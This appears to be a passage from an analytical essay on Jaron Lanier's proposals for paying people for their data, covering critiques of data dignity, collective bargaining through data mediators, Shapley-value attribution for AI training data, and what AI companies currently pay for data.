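Morozov's second objection was that money would change why people write for Wikipedia, which attracts more volunteers as a non-profit than it would as a start-up. Lanier answered that Wikipedia wouldn't pay anyone, because people would pay each other. He said that a central hub, unlike direct payment, creates "a very narrow range of winners". He accepted that many services would close, but thought those that were merely gatekeepers deserved to. Instagram could perhaps charge for special effects on photographs, but not for connecting friends.

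That changes who pays the writers but doesn't address their motives. An editor who gets a fraction of a cent from every reader has a reason to write about celebrities instead of moths, and to fight over whose sentence stays on the page. Volunteers could presumably set their own price at zero, but they would be working beside people who hadn't. Direct payment also doesn't guarantee that earnings would be spread widely. On a video site, a few singers get most of the attention because listeners choose them, and listeners would probably make the same choices if they paid them directly.

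Morozov (2013) was less persuasive when he asked whether a supermarket should send shoppers a cheque for choosing one brand of milk over another, and if not, why Amazon should. Many supermarkets do pay for that information, by giving discounts to shoppers whose loyalty cards record what they buy.

### Privacy at a price

Morozov also objected that the scheme requires "ubiquitous surveillance", and one of Lanier's examples supports him. Lanier told Been that if a government camera on a street corner recognises a passer-by, the government should pay that person. But to pay passers-by, the government would first have to identify them, even those who want to stay unrecognised. Payments for reading would create a similar problem, because the network would need some record of who had read what.

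Lanier answers that the surveillance already exists and costs the watchers too little. *How to Think about Privacy*, his article in Scientific American that autumn, proposes that people control their privacy by setting a price. Someone with a face-mounted camera could take a stranger's picture but might have to pay a prohibitive amount to look at it. Governments would have to pay too, so voters could limit spying by setting the tax rate.

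Lanier doubts that privacy laws can do the same job. He says that programmers move faster than legislators, and that employees of the National Security Agency broke even the agency's own secret rules to spy on people they were romantically interested in. He thinks no government could hire enough inspectors, whereas private accountants already check markets. He argues in the book that commercial rights are "better suited for the multitude of quirky little situations" that arise in life.

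A price is more flexible than a rule, but it isn't obviously easier to enforce. An agency that ignores its own rules could also leave the data it uses out of its accounts, though people who expected money would have a reason to complain. Another weakness of the tax argument is that the government would be paying the same public it taxes. If it collected $100 from everyone and paid everyone $100 for their data, the average citizen would be no poorer and the government would have the data.

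Lanier's best evidence is about insurance. He reports work by Eric Huang, a Stanford graduate student, who added a price for information to standard models of insurance. In these models, insurers that had to pay for people's data generally found it harder to pick only the lowest-risk customers, and covered people they would otherwise have excluded.

Morozov's "The Real Privacy Problem" (*MIT Technology Review*, 2013) argues that once enough people share their fitness data for some benefit, insurers will assume that anyone who refuses has something to hide, and charge them more. Morozov grants that selling data can protect the seller's own privacy, since sellers want to keep their data scarce, but he worries about the effect on everyone else and on democracy. In 1999, Lawrence Lessig had proposed an "electronic butler", a program that would negotiate with websites over its owner's data. Morozov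 objects that people who leave these decisions to a program, as they might to Lanier's decision-reduction firms, stop thinking about whom their choices hurt.

The earlier example of 1,000 insurance customers suggests that Morozov is right about data that people have a reason to reveal. Each of the 900 healthy customers saves $1,400 once the insurer can identify them, so they would hand over their records for free. The 100 who are ill can ask any price for theirs, but the insurer doesn't have to buy them, because it can treat anyone who refuses to share them as a bad risk. Payment might work better for data that insurers now collect without asking.

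The writer Cory Doctorow makes a more basic objection in *Unpermissioned research* (2026). He is attacking "data dividends", the proposal that companies such as Facebook pay users for their data, and doesn't mention Lanier. He argues that privacy is a human right, which people shouldn't be able to sell any more than they can sell themselves into slavery. Poor people would have to accept surveillance to get a few dollars a year that rich people could ignore. Companies already use such data to raise poorer people's prices and lower their wages, he says, so people who sold their data would end up needing to sell even more.

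Doctorow adds that private facts often belong to several people. A woman who puts a prohibitive price on her genetic data gains little privacy if her brother sells his for $5. Lanier's single adjustable price can't solve this problem, which requires a rule about what the brother may sell.

These objections are much stronger against payments for being watched than against payments for work. A translator who collects royalties on published sentences gives up hardly any privacy beyond a name and an account. Lanier puts both kinds of payment under one rule, but a society could adopt payments for work and forbid payments for being watched.

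### Why not tax the winners?

The New Inquiry's reviewer points out that many people lack the time, ability or inclination to trade data online all day. The reviewer would rather tax the rich and give the money to people who need it, which could support these people too. The Verge's reviewer doubts that market incentives alone would ever get enough people paid enough money to support a large middle class.

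Lanier had given his reply in the Edge talk, two years before the book. If machines did most of the work and the state supported everyone else, he said, people would have to rely entirely on democracy for their freedom, and argue and agree with their neighbours about how to live. He described money as "a system of people leaving each other alone by mutual agreement". He also claimed that whenever a society has simply taken care of very large numbers of people, the arrangement has eventually broken down, and that it might work only where people are very alike.

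The historical claim is too strong. Social Security has paid monthly pensions in the United States since 1940 and now supports tens of millions of people in a diverse country. But its popularity gives Lanier some support, because many pensioners feel they earned the money by paying in while they worked. Royalties might be similarly safe, since voters are slower to take away what people seem to have earned.

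But payments under Lanier's scheme would still depend on politics. The state would guarantee the identities through which people got paid, and a regulator might set the prices. A government that wanted to silence a critic could suspend the critic's identity, and a majority that wanted cheaper translations could vote to cut the legacy component, just as it could cut a pension. A flat payment out of taxes would also depend on the government, but the government could pay it without knowing what anyone had read, worn or translated.

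Lanier concedes that if hardly anyone had anything of value to offer, society would have to abandon the market. He doesn't expect that to happen, because people are endlessly interested in one another, and industries such as fashion, sport and tourism already depend more on taste than on need. But people could stay interested in one another without paying each other enough to live on. Anyone whose data brought in only a few dollars a year would still need a job or support from the state.

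## From micropayments to data dignity and payment for AI training data

People might earn only a few dollars from their data because it is worth no more, or because the companies that use it can pay less than it is worth. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018), published five years after the book, Lanier and four co-authors blame the companies. They object that companies treat user data as their own capital, as if the companies had created it by watching people. They propose treating data at least partly as labor that users perform and should be paid for.

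They call the dominant companies "data monopsonists". A monopsonist is a buyer with so few rivals that it can hold prices down. Suppose a company can get 100 people to write reviews for $1 each, but would have to offer everyone $1.50 to get 150. 100 reviews would cost $100 and 150 would cost $225, so the extra 50 would cost $125, or $2.50 each. If a review is worth $2 to the company, it will stop at 100, even though another 50 people would write one for $1.50. Rival buyers would hire those people and push up the price.

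In *Should we treat data as labor?*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Lanier and Weyl argue that siren servers get their power from network effects, which protect them from competitors. They doubt that competition alone will fix the problem. They want "data labor unions" that could call strikes and vouch for the quality of their members' data, and they raise the idea of a minimum data wage.

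Countries have labour laws mainly because workers are in a weak position. Nearly everyone needs a job, an employer can usually replace any one worker, and the contract lets the employer decide a lot later. Internet users are in a similar position. They can hardly stay offline, a platform loses very little if one of them leaves, and its terms let it find new uses for their data afterwards. This is a good argument for letting users organise, despite the obvious objection that scrolling through photographs takes little effort and isn't work, but it doesn't show that their data is worth much.

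### Why the bargaining moved to groups

In the book, Lanier was wary of unions and other levees, and wanted a universal network to pay each person automatically. By September 2018, he and the economist Glen Weyl wanted organisations to bargain on people's behalf. Their Harvard Business Review article, *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society*, begins with widespread dissatisfaction with free services funded by targeted advertising. It proposes "mediators of individual data", which would negotiate royalties or wages for their members and have a legal duty to put the members' interests first.

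One person has no leverage over a large company, but a group might. In a data strike, people stop using a service, block its trackers or delete their past data. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Data Leverage*, point out that each additional piece of data usually improves a model less than the one before, so losing a little data does little harm. Strikers can do more damage by targeting one part of a service, such as its recommendations for one genre of film, or by recruiting the service's heaviest users.

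Deleting old data hurts a company only if it also has to give up the models trained on it. In 2021, for example, the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete its facial recognition models as well as the customer photos it had used to train them. Vincent and colleagues also cite a survey in which 30 percent of respondents had stopped or changed their use of some company's technology in protest, though they weren't all protesting about the same thing at the same time.

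Group bargaining also suits data that reveals something about several people, like the genetic data in Doctorow's example. *Data Dignity*, a statement by RadicalxChange, the foundation Weyl co-founded, calls data "always deeply social" and demands collective bargaining over its use as well as its price. With collective bargaining, a family could agree not to sell its data, but a majority could also vote to sell data that a minority wanted to keep private.

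Whether data counts as labor also matters legally. American antitrust law lets employees form unions, but independent sellers who agree on a price can be prosecuted as a cartel. Mediators would probably need an exemption.

In Inner Cosmos' *Will AI kill our creativity or enhance it?* (2025), Lanier says that the programme's name changed from "data as labor" to "data dignity", a term he credits to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. The term's meaning also changed. Balwit's interview with Lanier, *Data Dignity* (2020), describes the basic idea as paying people more often for the value they create online, whereas *Prosocial Media*, by Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), defines it as "just collective bargaining over data value".

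### "There Is No A.I."

Lanier applied data dignity to chatbots and image generators in "There Is No A.I.", an April 2023 essay in The New Yorker. He thinks people can see a large model either as a new creature or as a collaboration among everyone whose work went into it. In USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, he calls these views "equivalent from a strict technical point of view", but he prefers the second because it leads people to ask who took part.

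In the essay, Lanier imagines somebody asking an AI for an animated film of their children in an oil-painted world of talking cats. The system would work out which painters, cat portraitists, voice actors and writers had been uniquely important to the result. They would get credit, and perhaps money. At first only a few contributors would qualify, though unions and guilds might later bring in more.

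This is a much smaller promise than the book's. Lanier said on the Inner Cosmos podcast that a chatbot asked for a Christmas card might list its top twelve sources. If asked for a cat playing the banjo, it might report that any of a million cats would have worked as a source. He therefore wants a "fungibility measure" of how easily other data could have replaced a source, as well as a measure of the source's influence. He accepts that a typical payment might be well under a nickel. Larger payments would go to people who supply something new, and he hopes they will form whole new "creative classes".

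A scheme that pays the top dozen sources sounds a lot like the winner-take-all markets that Lanier wanted to get rid of. He answers that an inventive society would keep creating new specialities, each with its own winners. His example is people who supply data for machines that print body extensions for flying in space. This may happen, but it's a hope about future demand, and he concedes that not everybody can be expected to be creative.

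Lanier's position in 2026 is much the same. In April, he compared crediting AI's sources to citation in science, where "we don't erase each other", according to Brown University's *In visit to Brown, Jaron Lanier says people are thinking about AI* (2026). In a May podcast, Foresight Institute's *Jaron Lanier on The AI future where humans get paid*, he repeated his objection to universal basic income and argued for an economy in which people earn money from what they contribute to AI. *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026) reports that Lanier has since compared a language model to Wikipedia, except that the model's contributors are less visible and far less willing.

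Some people in the industry tell Lanier that they already have all the data they need. He replies, in Beauty at Work's *The Promise and Peril of AI*, that this assumes nobody will ever create anything new. People surely will, but AI companies also train models by having them attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, which takes far less human writing. New human data could remain useful without creating jobs for very many people.

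### Dividing ten dollars

Two-way links can't identify the top twelve sources behind a model's output. A link can record that a company copied a translator's page, but during training each page slightly changes a huge number of the model's internal values. The model then uses all of those values together to produce sentences, so even a complete list of the training documents wouldn't show whose work mattered to a particular sentence. According to UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023), which summarises a talk by Lanier, he wants a "provenance calculation mechanism" to estimate this. Researchers call the problem data attribution.

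Working out how much each person's data is worth is hard even with two people. Suppose both supply the same phrase to a translation service, and having the phrase is worth $10 to the service. One way to measure a contribution is to remove it and see how much value the service loses. If either person leaves, the service still has the phrase from the other, so each contribution is valued at $0 and neither person is paid. If each person instead supplied half of the phrase, and half is useless alone, removing either half loses the whole $10, so the service would owe $20 in total for a phrase worth $10.

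The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, always adds up to the right total. Each person's share is the amount their arrival adds when people join one at a time, averaged over every possible order. When both people supply the whole phrase, the first to arrive adds $10 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets $5. When they supply half each, whoever arrives last adds the $10, so each again gets $5.

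A supplier can still cheat this method. If one of the two opens a second account and submits the phrase again, there seem to be three suppliers, each owed $3.33, and the person with two accounts collects $6.67.

The example also divides the whole $10 among the people who supplied the phrase, but the phrase earns nothing without the company's service, so the company should count as a participant too. The three participants can arrive in six orders. A supplier adds the $10 only when arriving second, right after the company, which happens in one of the six. Each supplier therefore gets $1.67 and the company gets $6.67. If 99 people supply the same phrase, the company's share rises to $9.90 and the suppliers split the remaining $0.10.

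If all 99 join one organisation and bargain as a single participant, they get $5 between them. This is the best argument for mediators, but their main weakness is that each person has a reason to stay out and let the others join. If one person stays out, the company again has two interchangeable suppliers, the organisation and the outsider, and each gets $1.67. The outsider keeps all of that, while the organisation's 98 members share theirs.

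Nobody can calculate exact Shapley values for a large model, because that would require training a new model for every possible group of contributors. Ten contributors can form 1,024 groups and thirty can form more than a billion, so researchers estimate instead. Influence methods use the model's parameters to predict how an answer would change if a document had counted for slightly more in training. In 2024, Google researchers scaled up such a method to trace facts in a model with eight billion parameters. They found that ordinary text search was better at finding documents that stated a fact, while their method was better at finding those that had affected the model's answer. The source that deserves credit for a fact may therefore not be the one that led the model to produce it.

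The Allen Institute for AI released a simpler tool, OLMoTrace, in 2025. Within seconds, it finds passages in a model's training data that match the model's answer word for word. This works because the institute publishes its training data, which most large companies don't. A match shows that the words were in the data, but not that the model got them from there. These tools are useful for research and for catching copied text, but they aren't accurate enough to determine how much to pay people for their data.

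Better measurement wouldn't settle every dispute. David Eagleman, the host of Inner Cosmos, suggested to Lanier that a poet credited with influencing an AI's poem had got everything from the surrounding culture. Lanier answered that people have to treat authors as real sources, partly as a matter of faith, and accept "rough justice". Copyright already works this way, since novelists get paid without anyone tracing what they learned from other novels.

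### What a household's data might earn

Eric Posner and Weyl gave the most optimistic well-known estimate in *Radical Markets* (2018), suggesting that a typical family of four could one day earn more than $20,000 a year from its data. They assumed that AI would grow to about a tenth of the economy over two decades and that people who supplied data would get two-thirds of the proceeds, which is roughly labour's share of income elsewhere. The figure is consistent with these assumptions. A tenth of American output in 2018 was about $6,300 per person. Two-thirds of that is $4,200, or nearly $17,000 for four people, and ordinary growth would take it past $20,000.

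The two-thirds share is the weak point. It comes from an economy in which workers can quit, and it is more than the suppliers got in the $10 example, even when united.

Current revenue gives a much lower figure. Facebook took in about $227 per user in the United States and Canada in 2023, the last year for which Meta published the number. Alphabet, Google's parent, had American revenue of about $170 billion in 2024, or about $500 per resident, including sales that have little to do with users' data. Together, that makes about $2,900 a year for a family of four. Paying out two-thirds would give the family roughly $1,900 and leave the companies to cover all their other expenses with the rest. Much of Posner and Weyl's estimate depends on growth that hasn't happened yet, but today's revenue doesn't refute it, because they were writing about a future AI industry.

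Economists have also found a reason people would sell their data for less than they think it is worth. Suppose two colleagues drive to work together, so either one's phone reveals where both of them are. Each would want $10 to be tracked if the other weren't. Once one has sold, the other has little left to hide and will accept $1. If each expects the other to sell, both will accept $1, and a company can pay $2 in total instead of $20. Daron Acemoglu and three co-authors set out the general version in *Too Much Data* (2022).

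This weakens the monopsony explanation. A rival company could also buy from the second colleague for $1, so more competition wouldn't necessarily raise the price. The colleagues would do better by negotiating together, so the result supports mediators even though it undermines part of the original case for them.

### What AI companies pay, and to whom

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors. The settlement covers about 482,000 books, at roughly $3,000 each before legal fees. For most trade books, the author and publisher split the money equally unless they agree otherwise.

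The judge had ruled that training on the books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that building a library of pirated copies wasn't. Anthropic was therefore paying for how it got the books, and the authors didn't win a right to be paid for training. The company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, but most didn't qualify for payment, often because they were duplicates or nobody had registered the copyright in time. The payment is also made only once, however often Claude draws on a book, whereas Lanier wanted royalties.

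Licensing deals bring in regular money, mostly for large owners of text. OpenAI's deal with the newspaper publisher News Corp was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years, and Amazon reportedly agreed to pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Authors sometimes get a direct share. In 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 per book for a three-year licence, and kept the same amount.

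Google reportedly pays the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year to license posts written by its users. The fee goes to the company, not the users. Reddit had about 73 million daily users when the deal became public, so splitting the whole fee among them would have given each only about 80 cents a year.

Pay-per-crawl schemes look more like micropayments. Crawlers are programs that copy web pages for AI companies, among others. In July 2025, the internet company Cloudflare began testing a system that lets a website block a crawler unless the crawler's operator pays a set price for each page. The website's owner gets the money, and an AI company that has copied a page once can keep using it for its model without paying again. Really Simple Licensing, a standard launched by a group of web publishers that September, also lets a site ask for a payment each time a model uses the site's work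 in an answer. That is close to what Lanier proposed, but it requires AI companies to agree and somebody to solve the attribution problem.

STIM, a Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters, may be the nearest thing to a working mediator. In September 2025 it introduced a licence for AI companies and required them to use software that traces the songs behind each output. STIM already had the members, their contracts and a list of who wrote what, but nobody has a comparable list for holiday photographs or product reviews.

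AI companies also pay people to create training data. Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists for this work, said in late 2025 that it was paying more than 30,000 contractors about $1.5 million a day. That averages about $50 a day each, though many work part-time. They are roughly the kind of new workers Lanier hopes for, but they earn wages and don't collect royalties when a model's output draws on their data.

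AI companies evidently pay when an owner can sue them or shut them out, or when the data doesn't exist yet. An ordinary user who posted a review ten years ago has none of these advantages. Schneier on Security's *The AI Dividend* (2023) proposes that large technology companies pay into a fund according to what their models produce, and that the fund pay every American, so nobody would have to trace whose data was used. But the sums would need to be far larger than today's, since even Anthropic's settlement, divided among all Americans, would come to less than $5 each.

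Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data as a Human Right*, also appeal to dignity, but they conclude that personal data shouldn't be an ordinary commodity. They accept that society has to decide who gets the money from data, but don't want people's dignity to depend on a price. Doctorow's warning that poor people would be unable to refuse such payments applies to data dignity too. An offer of $1,900 a year is almost a tenth of a family income of $20,000, but less than one percent of an income of $200,000. A mediator that negotiated a better price would make the offer even harder for the poorer family to refuse. A dividend wouldn't put the same pressure on them, because they would get it whether or not they gave up any data.
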